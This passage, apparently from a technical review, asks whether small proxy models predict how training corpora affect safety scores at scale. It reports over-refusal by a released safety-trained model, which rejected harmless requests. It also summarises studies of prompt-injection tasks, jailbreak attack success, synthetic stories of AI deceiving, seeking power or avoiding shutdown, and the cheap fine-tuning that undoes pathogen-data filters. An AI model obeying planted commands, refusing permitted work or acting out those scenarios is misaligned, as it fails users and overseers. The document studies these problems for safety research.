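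Prompt Injection is more worrying because models may do best at about the size of the proxy. In this test, the model has to repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, such as one to list the seven dwarves, without obeying it. McKenzie and colleagues found that very small models couldn't do the task at all. Loss fell until about 10²¹ operations, then rose in every family as the models began to obey the planted commands. A 1B proxy is close to that low point. Post-training added to the problem, since some of the highest losses at large sizes came from models trained to follow instructions.

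McKenzie and colleagues think scores can plausibly recover in larger models when an easier task or misleading examples caused the decline, because a capable enough model can infer the intended task. They find the trend harder to predict when a model imitates bad patterns or repeats memorized text. Bias, toxicity and common misconceptions belong to this second group, so the six U-shaped tests are weak evidence that safety scores will recover with size.

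### A turning curve and a change of ranking

The PaLM results show that a developer can't extrapolate a score from a few small models. They can't show whether two corpora would change places, because Wei and colleagues tested one family of models and did not vary its corpus. Both things could be true of the same test. In the table below, corpus A follows PaLM's rounded scores on Hindsight Neglect, and the other two columns are invented:

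| Model size | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 47% | 52% | 20% |
| 8B | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| 62B | 45% | 50% | 88% |
| 540B | 88% | 93% | 95% |

Corpus B gives a score 5 points higher than corpus A at every model size. Both curves fall and then rise as the models get larger, but the 1B models still rank the two corpora correctly for every larger size. Corpus C teaches the model faster, so its curve reaches each stage one size earlier. At 1B, the model trained on C has already learned the misleading rule and scores lower than the model trained on A, which is still guessing. A developer comparing the 1B models would therefore reject C, even though it is better than A at all three larger sizes.

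The same could happen on BBQ. A model that guesses has a bias score of zero, and a corpus that helps a proxy understand the questions may raise that score before the model learns to answer "unknown". The better corpus would then look more biased at 1B. McKenzie and colleagues found some indirect evidence that more training can move a model along the curve. When they tested copies of Anthropic's models saved during training, scores on some tests got worse as training went on, especially in the larger models.

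In the contest, the closest thing to a real comparison of corpora is the comparison between model families. On Sig Figs, every family started near chance. At large sizes, PaLM rose well above it, Chinchilla and OPT stayed close to it, and the rest fell well below. Comparing the smallest models would not have revealed these differences. On Memo Trap, by contrast, all the families followed similar curves, which McKenzie and colleagues take as a sign that the choice of corpus matters little on that task.

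But model families differ in more than their corpora. The largest Chinchilla model trained on about four times as many tokens as the largest Gopher model. So the divergence on Sig Figs could have nothing to do with the training text, and it isn't a case of two corpora swapping rank.

### Web text and truthful answers

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of training data across 92 published base models with 11M to 110B parameters. For each of 12 tests, they trained a program to predict a model's score from its number of parameters and training tokens. They then added details of each model's design and training data and measured how much the predictions improved.

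Model size and training length explained scores on TruthfulQA less well than scores on any other test. A standard scaling curve accounted for 29% of the variation between models on TruthfulQA, compared with 85% on a set of grade-school math problems. Adding the extra details cut the average prediction error on TruthfulQA from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points, a modest gain given that predicting the median score for every model gave an error of only 3.72 points.

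Many developers don't publish their full training corpora, so Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used a language model to sort them by type. Among models with known corpora, the share of weblike output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web pages in the training text. Models that wrote more weblike text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA.

This fits the idea that models pick up misconceptions from the web, but it is only a correlation. Developers who used less web text may also have filtered it better or added textbooks. Liu and colleagues therefore trained three 460M models on 10B tokens each, changing the share of web text and keeping the proportions of the other sources fixed:

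| Share of web text | TruthfulQA accuracy | Margin loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.86% | 0.2363 |
| 50% | 28.40% | 0.2342 |
| 90% | 28.03% | 0.2462 |

The margin loss compares the probability of the best true answer with that of the best false one. As the larger analysis predicted, accuracy falls steadily as the share of web text rises, but the total drop is equivalent to about seven of the 817 questions. Even if two of these models disagreed on only 5% of the questions, a difference below about 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers appear to have used one seed for each mixture.

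The 30% and 50% mixtures swap ranks between the two columns. Both columns cover the same models, so the swap comes from the choice of score, and the difference in loss is small enough to be noise. Testing whether more web text makes large models less truthful would require training models of several sizes on the same mixtures and scoring them all the same way.

### Calibration

A model that becomes confidently wrong is also badly calibrated, and the PaLM results give a minimum for the calibration error. On a two-option question, the model's probability for its chosen answer is at least 50%. The 8B model got 20% of the Hindsight Neglect questions right, so its average confidence was at least 30 points too high and its expected calibration error was at least 0.30. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 0.03 for the 1B model and 0.05 for the 62B model. Calibration can therefore get much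 worse with size before it recovers, at least on questions designed to mislead.

On ordinary questions, the trend is more favorable. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger base models, up to 52B parameters, were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on an exam-style test, but that the match was noticeably worse after post-training.

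Kadavath and colleagues also found poor calibration after preference training, but they could repair much of it by adjusting one number, the temperature T:

New probability of an answer = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Here p is the original probability of the answer, and the sum runs over all the options. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. After post-training, a developer can choose T using a set of questions whose answers are known.

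If a corpus only makes a model more confident on every subject, this adjustment can remove the difference, so the developer needn't choose a corpus for its calibration. An effect that varied by subject would be harder to correct. If a model were overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history, raising T would improve its calibration on medicine but worsen it on history.

The corpus comparisons on toxicity, bias and capability did not report calibration error, so they can't show whether small models rank corpora correctly on it. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they scored four of their tests with the Brier score:

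Brier score = average of Σ (p_k − y_k)²

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives to option k, and y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. On XNLI, which tests in several languages whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, adding the share of web text in the corpus as a predictor cut the prediction error by 16%. On the other three tests, adding details of data and design cut it by 3% to 5%.

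That is weak evidence about calibration, because the Brier score also improves when a model knows more. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.50 if it gives both options 50% and is right half the time, but 0.18 (lower is better) if it gives its answer 90% and is right nine times out of ten. The web share may also have improved the XNLI predictions because it reflects which languages a corpus contains.

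A comparison of corpora would therefore need calibration error and accuracy for each model, at several sizes and both before and after post-training.

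## Refusal and other safety behaviour in models of 1B to 8B parameters

Refusal depends on post-training even more than calibration does, so researchers who study it in small models usually post-train them first. When one group made the same change to the fine-tuning data of 1B and 8B models, all of them complied with more harmful requests, but their compliance rates differed greatly. Three other groups put safety material into the main training corpus. Their results show how much a ranking can depend on the training stage and on how the model generates text, but not whether the ranking holds in larger models, because each group worked at a single model size.

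### Measuring refusal in a base model

A base model may continue a harmful request with similar requests, or with a forum thread in which people argue about it. A judge has to label the output as refusal or compliance, and often neither label fits.

Some base models do refuse harmful requests, though. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of the same models on 200 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 47.5% before post-training and 96.0% after, and Ministral 3 8B refused 29.5% before and 85.5% after. Base models may refuse because developers now filter the main training corpus for safety or add safety examples to it. Web pages that quote chatbots' refusals could have the same effect. If one base model refuses more than another, it may therefore only have been trained on more text of this kind, and the difference could disappear once both models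 learn to refuse from the same post-training examples.

Researchers have two ways around the problem. The first is to rewrite each request as the opening of a harmful text and see whether the base model continues it. This gives an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produce harmful output. The second is to give every model the same short post-training on example chats, including some refusals, so that it replies in a form a judge can classify. But post-training can push every attack success rate close to zero and hide the differences between corpora.

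### Safety text in the corpus of a 1.7B model

Both methods appear in the work of Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and then changed the corpus in four ways:

- A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the danger or the historical context.
- The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
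- Some of those dialogues became educational articles about the ethics of the request.
- A warning tag appeared at random points in harmful text, taking up about 5% of its length.

The warning tag allows a text generation method called SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the tag next.

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7B models and measured attack success at three stages. They took the last measurement after fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems unrelated to safety.

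| Stage | Ordinary corpus | Safety corpus | Safety corpus with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After math fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The main claim is a fall from 38.8% to about 8%, but SafeBeam accounts for almost half of that. The corpus alone accounts for about 16 points.

After post-training, the gap between the corpora was only 0.9 points, which would be slightly under two standard errors even with 1,000 requests. A developer who tested only the post-trained models could easily have concluded that the corpora were equally safe, but the difference would have returned as soon as a customer fine-tuned the model on math. The 15-point gap between the base models was a better predictor in this case.

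The researchers also built up the corpus step by step and measured attack success after the math fine-tuning:

| Corpus | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 23.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model 5 points worse than training on raw text. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it, which fits the finding that training on some 4chan posts can help once a model has been post-trained. The value of the moral education text is less certain, because the paper gives the final figure as 20.0% elsewhere and a difference of 2 to 5 points between single training runs could be chance.

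Maini and colleagues also checked for excessive refusals using 300 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and found no loss of helpfulness from the safety corpus. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, refused to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for diapers.

*Beyond Safe Data* also illustrates that the level of such a score means little outside its own experiment. On what appears to be the same set of text openings, its ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 9.89%, compared with 44.1% for Maini and colleagues' ordinary model. Training on text with regular safety reflections lowered the rate to 2.92% in one version and 1.01% in another. All three rates are well below the 28.8% of Maini and colleagues' safety-trained base model, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for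 that comparison to mean much.

### When to introduce the safety text

Maini and colleagues used the safety text from the start of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that work, tests later starts. The team trained 1.7B models on 600B tokens and introduced the safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model, which the team calls a 100% start, trained on safe text throughout.

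These were the start times with the lowest attack success:

| Stage | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After math fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Sam and colleagues did not include a model trained on raw text, so the comparison doesn't show whether safe-only text is also worse than raw text at this stage.

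The best start time depends on how the model generates text, even among models of the same size. A developer who ranked the four options using ordinary sampling and then released a large model with SafeBeam would probably choose the wrong one. The best start time also depends on the kind of test. Against an automated search for text that would make the models comply, SafeBeam worked best with starts at 20% or 60% rather than 0%. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to these attacks.

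Starting the safety text earlier didn't seem to harm the models in other ways. Average accuracy on seven ordinary tests was 37.2% when it started at 0% and 35.6% when it started at 60%. Models that saw the safety text earlier were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues varied both when a model starts seeing safety text and how much it sees, because a later start also means less text. They point out that safety did not improve steadily with the amount, so timing probably matters too. The spread they report for attack success comes from generating five sets of answers and leaves out variation between training runs, so the gap between starts at 20% and 60% may be noise.

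It is also unclear how to apply the result to a larger run. Twenty percent of 600B tokens is 120B. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, a developer could start adding safety text after 20% of training, which is 3 trillion tokens, or after 120B tokens, which is less than 1% of training. The second option could be better if the model needs a fixed amount of general text before safety text helps. Training models of one size for one length can't show which starting point is better.

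### Text about well and badly behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a less direct influence on safety, namely stories and articles about how AI systems behave. They trained 6.9B-parameter models on 500B tokens of web text and then on 50B tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model was trained on the ordinary corpus, and another on a version from which a word-based filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

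The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the bad action. Random guessing gives 50%. Tice and colleagues included 1B tokens of multiple-choice questions in the later stage of training to make the model familiar with the format.

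They also varied when the documents appeared, and in some versions included them only in an extra 1B tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. The table gives results on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. The two post-trained columns use the same models with different instructions, one with "You are an AI assistant" and the other with a version that adds "helpful, honest, and harmless".

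| Corpus | Base model | Post-trained, plain instruction | Post-trained, "harmless" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AI throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good AI at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The documents about good AI had by far the largest useful effect. They also lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 39.6% to 5.9% on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The documents about bad AI, when included throughout training, barely changed the rate on those questions (40.1%).

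After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad AI throughout training was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Among the four main corpora (excluding the versions with documents only at the end), the rankings before and after post-training agreed on four of the six pairs, a decision accuracy of 67%. Both pairs that changed order involved the bad-AI corpus, which ranked last before post-training and second after it.

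Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. But when the model saw the documents only at the end, it stayed more misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training, so the two models ranked in the same order before and after. A developer therefore can't apply a simple correction, such as assuming that text about bad behavior will always help after post-training.

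Another puzzle is that the bad-AI model's misalignment rate fell sharply early in the 50B-token stage, although the share of documents about bad AI had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error that would explain the drop. They trained each model once, using about 20,000 H100 GPU hours per run. Their reported standard errors, roughly 1 to 2 points, come from eight versions of the prompt. Varying the prompt is sensible because base models can strongly favor whichever option comes first, but it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. The effect of the good-AI documents is too large for that difference to matter much. Repeating the bad-AI run would be more useful, because the reversal depends on that model.

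The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might shrink the corpus effect further or change the order again.

Tice and colleagues say their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest ones in use. By the usual rule of thumb, each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, around 1/22,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. They cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that the influence of early training grows with model size and the amount of data, but they say the exact relationship is unknown. One open question is whether a larger model needs the same number of documents or the same share. One percent of their corpus is about 5.5B tokens, while one percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 150B. They also leave open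 whether the effects would survive much more post-training.

### The same unsafe examples at 1B and 8B

The best direct comparison across sizes comes from Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behavior back to its training data. To check that unsafe data mattered, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary chats, with and without unsafe examples. They separately tested 97 examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response and 70 from JailbreakBench, each set making up less than 1% of the training data.

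This study fine-tuned already trained models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results therefore concern the choice of chat data for post-training and don't show what effect the same text would have in the main training corpus.

GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full and detailed compliance, counted as a successful attack. Each cell gives attack success without and then with the unsafe examples:

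| Test | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 4.7% → 9.3% | 11.3% → 17.3% | 32.0% → 40.7% |
| XSTest-response | 62.0% → 74.0% | 52.0% → 68.0% | 62.0% → 86.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 33.3% → 38.7% | 47.3% → 52.7% | 56.0% → 60.0% |

Attack success rose in all nine comparisons. A developer who tested the two sets of chats on either 1B model would have picked the safer set for the 8B model too.

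The level of compliance was much harder to predict. Without unsafe examples, the 8B model complied with ToxicChat requests almost seven times as often as Pythia-1B. Some of that gap probably reflects ability, because a small model that tries to help but writes something vague or muddled won't score a 5. Factors other than size also matter, since the two 1B models differ by 7 points on ToxicChat and 14 on JailbreakBench.

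The corpus effect grew with model size on two of the tests. In the order of the columns, it was about 5, 6 and 9 points on ToxicChat and 12, 16 and 24 on XSTest-response. On JailbreakBench it was 5 points in both small models and 4 in the large one. In relative terms, however, the ToxicChat effect was larger in Pythia-1B, where unsafe examples doubled attack success, than in the 8B model, where they raised it by about a quarter.

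These figures are also very noisy. The percentages match five replies to each prompt in tests of 30, 10 and 30 prompts, the sizes of Jiao and colleagues' held-out sets. If those were the tests, successful ToxicChat attacks on Pythia-1B rose from 7 to 14 out of 150. In the 8B model, the rise of 8.7 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points if all 150 replies are independent, and more if replies to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. No single ToxicChat result is convincing, but all nine comparisons show a rise, which is hard to explain by chance. Because the comparisons share models and prompts, they are weaker evidence than nine independent experiments would be.

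A later step in the same work also suggests that the results are noisy. Jiao and colleagues used four methods to find the 30 most suspicious training examples, removed them and trained again. On JailbreakBench, most of the methods identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly. Yet Pythia-1B's attack success after the removal was between 42.0% and 48.0%, higher than the 38.7% it had when trained with all the unsafe examples. The increase probably reflects variation between training runs rather than an effect of removing unsafe examples. If so, results on this test can vary by several points, as much as the 5-point effect it is supposed to detect.

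More runs would be feasible. One fine-tuning run takes about 4 GPU hours for a 1B model and 24 for the 8B model, so ten seeds for each of the two sets of chats would take about 80 GPU hours at 1B and 480 at 8B. Testing on several hundred prompts instead of 30 would help just as much. The experiment could also compare two ordinary collections of chats, which is closer to the choice a developer faces than whether to add examples known to be unsafe.

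### How the judge's wording changes the score

Even with enough seeds and prompts, the score depends on the instructions given to the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six large assistants to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under each of 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by up to 20.1 points.

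The order of the models was more stable. Zhang measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average tau was 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means that two sets of instructions ordered (1 + 0.89) / 2, or about 94%, of the model pairs the same way. Six models form 15 pairs, so on average slightly less than one pair changed order. When three different models served as judges, tau fell to 0.74, which corresponds to 87% of pairs in the same order and about two pairs in a different order.

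Most of the changes were among models in the middle of the ranking. Under one set of judge instructions, GLM-5 had a harmful-response rate of 21.1% and Claude Sonnet 18.7%. Under another, the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%, so the order reversed. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12 sets of instructions, but its harmful-response rate exceeded GLM-5's by anywhere from 5 to 15 percentage points. The wording of the judge's instructions can therefore triple the difference between two models without changing their order.

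Models trained on two plausible corpora are more likely to score like the models in the middle than those at the extremes. If their scores differ by 3 points, a new wording could easily reverse their order. Sampling error alone makes such a gap doubtful. With 400 requests and rates near 15%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their results are independent, and somewhat less if they often fail on the same requests.

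As with Perspective API, a developer should therefore use the same version of the judge, with the same instructions, for both corpora and both model sizes. The developer could also score the saved replies under several wordings of the instructions, which requires no new training, and treat the corpora as tied if their order keeps changing. This makes the result depend less on one wording but can't correct a mistake that all the wordings share. Zhang had no human ratings to show which instructions were the most accurate.

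Some of the instability is easy to avoid. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, and their average harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points between wordings, which alone could move the overall score by about 10 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. A developer mainly worried about weapons or cybercrime could score copyright separately and get a steadier comparison.

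Zhang tested large assistants that write clear answers. The judge's wording may matter more for 1B models, because it can affect whether an answer that attempts the request but does it badly counts as compliance. Jiao and colleagues released their fine-tuned models, so anyone could generate replies to a larger set of requests and score them under several wordings. That would show whether the agreement between 1B and 8B models depends on using a judge that counts only full compliance.

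## Data filters whose effect grows with model size

Jiao and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggested that the effect of unsafe data can grow with model size, but they were too noisy to confirm this. Experiments that filter a whole subject out of the main training corpus, at several model sizes, give clearer evidence. In language models and protein models, the effect of the filter grew steadily with size. In image models, a filter against unsafe pictures had about the same effect at both sizes tested.

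The subject filters don't target any of the four safety scores. They target what a model knows about a topic that someone could misuse.

### Removing medical words

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while keeping text about biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have any.

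The researchers compared document filters, which drop whole pages, with token filters, which act on single words or pieces of words. In token filtering, a classifier judges each token using the text on both sides of it, so "virus" can stay in an article about computer security. In one version, the model still reads the tokens classified as medical but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

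The token filter is more precise because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, so dropping whole documents leaves a lot of medical text in the corpus. It also removes a lot of non-medical text, since about half the tokens in the dropped documents weren't medical.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as lost compute. They took the loss that a filtered model reached on medical articles and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

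Slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so training computation rises with the square of the parameter count. The 1.8B model trained without medical tokens therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary 22M model (1.8B / √7,000), and the document-filtered model did about as well as an ordinary 330M model.

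The 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated, since the largest model in the comparison used only about 890 times as much computation as the smallest, which had 61M parameters. The trend that both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew is more reliable than the exact number. Quality filters, by contrast, can lose their advantage over raw text as compute increases.

The slowdown grows because the filtered models' loss on medical text falls more slowly as computation increases. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss is a × C^(−α) and a filtered model's is b × C^(−β), where C is computation and β is smaller than α. Then

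Slowdown = (b / a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the slowdown by ten.

Measuring a filter's effect as lost compute also makes it seem to grow faster than a plain difference in scores would. Loss improves more slowly as it falls, so the same gap takes more computation to close. With α = 0.05 (an invented value), a gap of 0.4 corresponds to about a 7-fold slowdown when the ordinary model's loss is 4.0, and about a 12-fold slowdown when it is 3.0. Part of the trend could therefore come from the choice of unit.

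### When the proxy is too weak for the test

Rathi and Radford also tested their smaller models on medical exams and other benchmarks, but the unfiltered models were too weak for the scores to show whether filtering had worked. Loss on held-out medical articles did show the effect, and token filtering beat document filtering at every size.

In early experiments, even the 1.8B models did poorly on the benchmarks after training on ordinary web pages, so Rathi and Radford switched to educational ones. They also fine-tuned the models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models then scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as the unfiltered model on questions outside biology and medicine. Token filtering also made correct free-form answers to health questions about ten times rarer.

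A developer who gave medical exams to 500M-parameter proxy models might have decided that the filter was useless. Measuring loss would have led to the right decision, but it is a less demanding test. Rathi and Radford point out that masking tokens directly affects the loss, so a higher loss alone doesn't prove that the model has lost a usable skill.

### Viral proteins at five sizes

The same contrast appears in protein language models, which represent a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in hidden letters much as BERT fills in words. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. Developers of open biology models already use filters of this kind to make the models less helpful for designing pathogens.

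All the models trained on about 315B tokens. Removing every viral protein took out only 0.9% of the sequences. The table shows how this removal changed the models' results on viral proteins. The mutation score is the rank correlation between a model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein and laboratory measurements of those effects.

| Model | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in mutation score |
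|---|---|---|
| 8M | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35M | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150M | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650M | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3B | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A nat is the unit of loss when the calculation uses natural logarithms. An increase of 0.173 nats means the model gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average, while an increase of 0.006 means less than 1%. On non-viral proteins, the filter changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

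The corpus effect on loss was therefore almost 30 times as large at 3B as at 8M. This compares differences in loss directly, so the growth doesn't come from converting them into compute. The effect had the same direction at all five sizes. The mutation score would have been a much worse guide, because its change was statistically significant only at 650M and 3B, and at 8M the filtered model did slightly better.

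The filter lowered large models' scores more because large models learn more about viruses without it. The smallest model had learned so little about viruses that removing them from the training data hardly mattered. Between 8M and 3B parameters, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, while the score on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 either way. The pronoun effect in the Pythia models also grew with size and may have a similar explanation.

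Maiwald and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that removed proteins resembling viral ones, 4.8% of the sequences in all. This test is closer to a developer's usual problem of choosing between two reasonable filters. The stricter filter added only 0.0005 nats to the viral loss at 8M and 0.0007 at 35M, neither distinguishable from zero. At 3B it added 0.086 nats, about 1.5 times the looser filter's whole effect. A developer using 35M proxies would have seen no clear difference between the two filters and might have picked the looser one to keep more data.

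The increase in loss varied widely between viruses. At 650M parameters, 82% of the total increase came from viruses that infect humans but aren't on the biosecurity control lists the researchers used, a group dominated by retroviruses. Loss rose by 0.361 nats on that group, 0.070 on the listed pathogens and 0.008 on influenza A. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses better than any other family, which fits the idea that a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned.

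The researchers trained each model once, and their significance tests account for variation between proteins but not between training runs. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the effect grew steadily over five model sizes. They also cite Roland and colleagues (2026), who report the same trend in language models of 50M to 5B parameters.

The effect of filtering also depends on training length. On a separate validation set, the looser filter's effect at 650M grew from 0.038 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.107 nats after 150,000. A small, briefly trained proxy would understate the effect because of both its size and its short training.

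### The cost of undoing a filter

Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on the missing data, so the cost of doing this is itself a safety measure. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. These are the costs for the stricter filter on one group of viruses, mostly those that infect bacteria, in units of 10¹⁸ operations:

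| Model | Computation needed to recover |
|---|---|
| 8M and 35M | Less than 0.04 |
| 150M | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650M | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3B | 14–24 |

The smallest models had already recovered from the filtering when the researchers first tested them, so a developer using them as proxies would have learned only that the filter was very easy to undo. It was still easy to undo at 3B parameters, taking about $80 of computing time by the highest estimate.

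Recovery takes more compute in larger models partly because they use more compute per token. From 150M to 650M parameters, the compute needed for recovery rose at least ninefold while compute per token rose about fourfold, so the larger model also needed more data. From 650M to 3B, compute per token rose 4.1 times, which could account for the whole increase in the compute needed for recovery.

Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite, that larger models recovered with less fine-tuning as a proportion of their original training. But their largest model trained on about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest, while all the protein models trained on the same number. If the largest model needed ten times as many tokens to recover as the smallest, its proportion would still be two thirds lower. So the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

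### Unsafe images at 1.2B and 3.6B

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, filtered unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, from the training data of models that generate images from text. They trained two sizes of model on about 8M images, with and without the 1.2% that a classifier had marked as unsafe. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. These are the shares of unsafe output:

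| Model | No unsafe training images | 1.2% unsafe | Corpus effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 points |
| 3.6B | 16.3% | 19.7% | 3.4 points |

The smaller model ranked the corpora correctly and estimated the effect well. The apparent shrinkage is well within the noise. Each rate has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.8 points, even before counting variation between training runs.

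A threefold range of sizes is too narrow to reveal much about a trend. If the effect had grown with size as quickly as the protein models' loss gap did between 650M and 3B, it would have reached about 5 points. The measured effect of 3.4 points makes growth that fast less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The developer's choice of test mattered more here than the size of the proxy. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe whatever the training data, so a test with only ordinary prompts would have missed the effect. Further training also shrank the effect: after Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.2B models on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, the unsafe rates rose to 25.3% and 26.6%, a gap of only 1.3 points.

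### A fixed share or a fixed number of harmful documents

A proxy usually trains on a much smaller corpus than the target. Developers normally take a random sample, which keeps the percentage of harmful documents the same but reduces their number. This is a fair test if the effect of those documents depends on their percentage rather than their number.

The image experiments suggest that the percentage of unsafe images in the training data matters more than their number. The 1.2B model's unsafe rate was 20.6% with 96,000 unsafe images among 7.94M, and 26.2% with the same 96,000 among 1M. With about 12,000 among 1M, which restores the original share of 1.2%, the rate was 21.5%, not significantly different from 20.6%.

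All these runs processed the same total number of images, so each image in the 1M corpus appeared in training about eight times as often. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether this repetition could be the real cause by training one model, on data with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

For text, by contrast, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of harmful documents needed to produce an effect stayed nearly constant across model sizes. If that holds for the documents a developer is worried about, a small proxy model trained on the same percentage of them as the large model can have far too few to produce the effect.

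Suppose that a model picks up some harmful behavior once it has seen 500 documents of a certain kind, and that one document in ten million is of that kind. Both numbers are invented. At 1,000 tokens per document, a proxy corpus of 100B tokens has 100 million documents and a target corpus of 15 trillion tokens has 15 billion:

| Harmful documents left | Proxy corpus | Target corpus |
|---|---|---|
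| No filter | 10 | 1,500 |
| Filter that catches 60% | 4 | 600 |
| Filter that catches 90% | 1 | 150 |

The proxy trains on far fewer than 500 relevant documents in every case, so all three corpora look equally safe. The target model learns the behavior without a filter and with the weaker filter, but not with the stronger one. Based on the proxy's results, the developer would see no reason to use the stronger filter, or any filter.

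One remedy is to put all 1,500 documents into the proxy corpus. That raises their share 150-fold, so the proxy will overstate the effect if it depends on the percentage of such documents. Training one proxy with the same percentage as the large model's corpus and another with the same number would at least show how much the choice matters.

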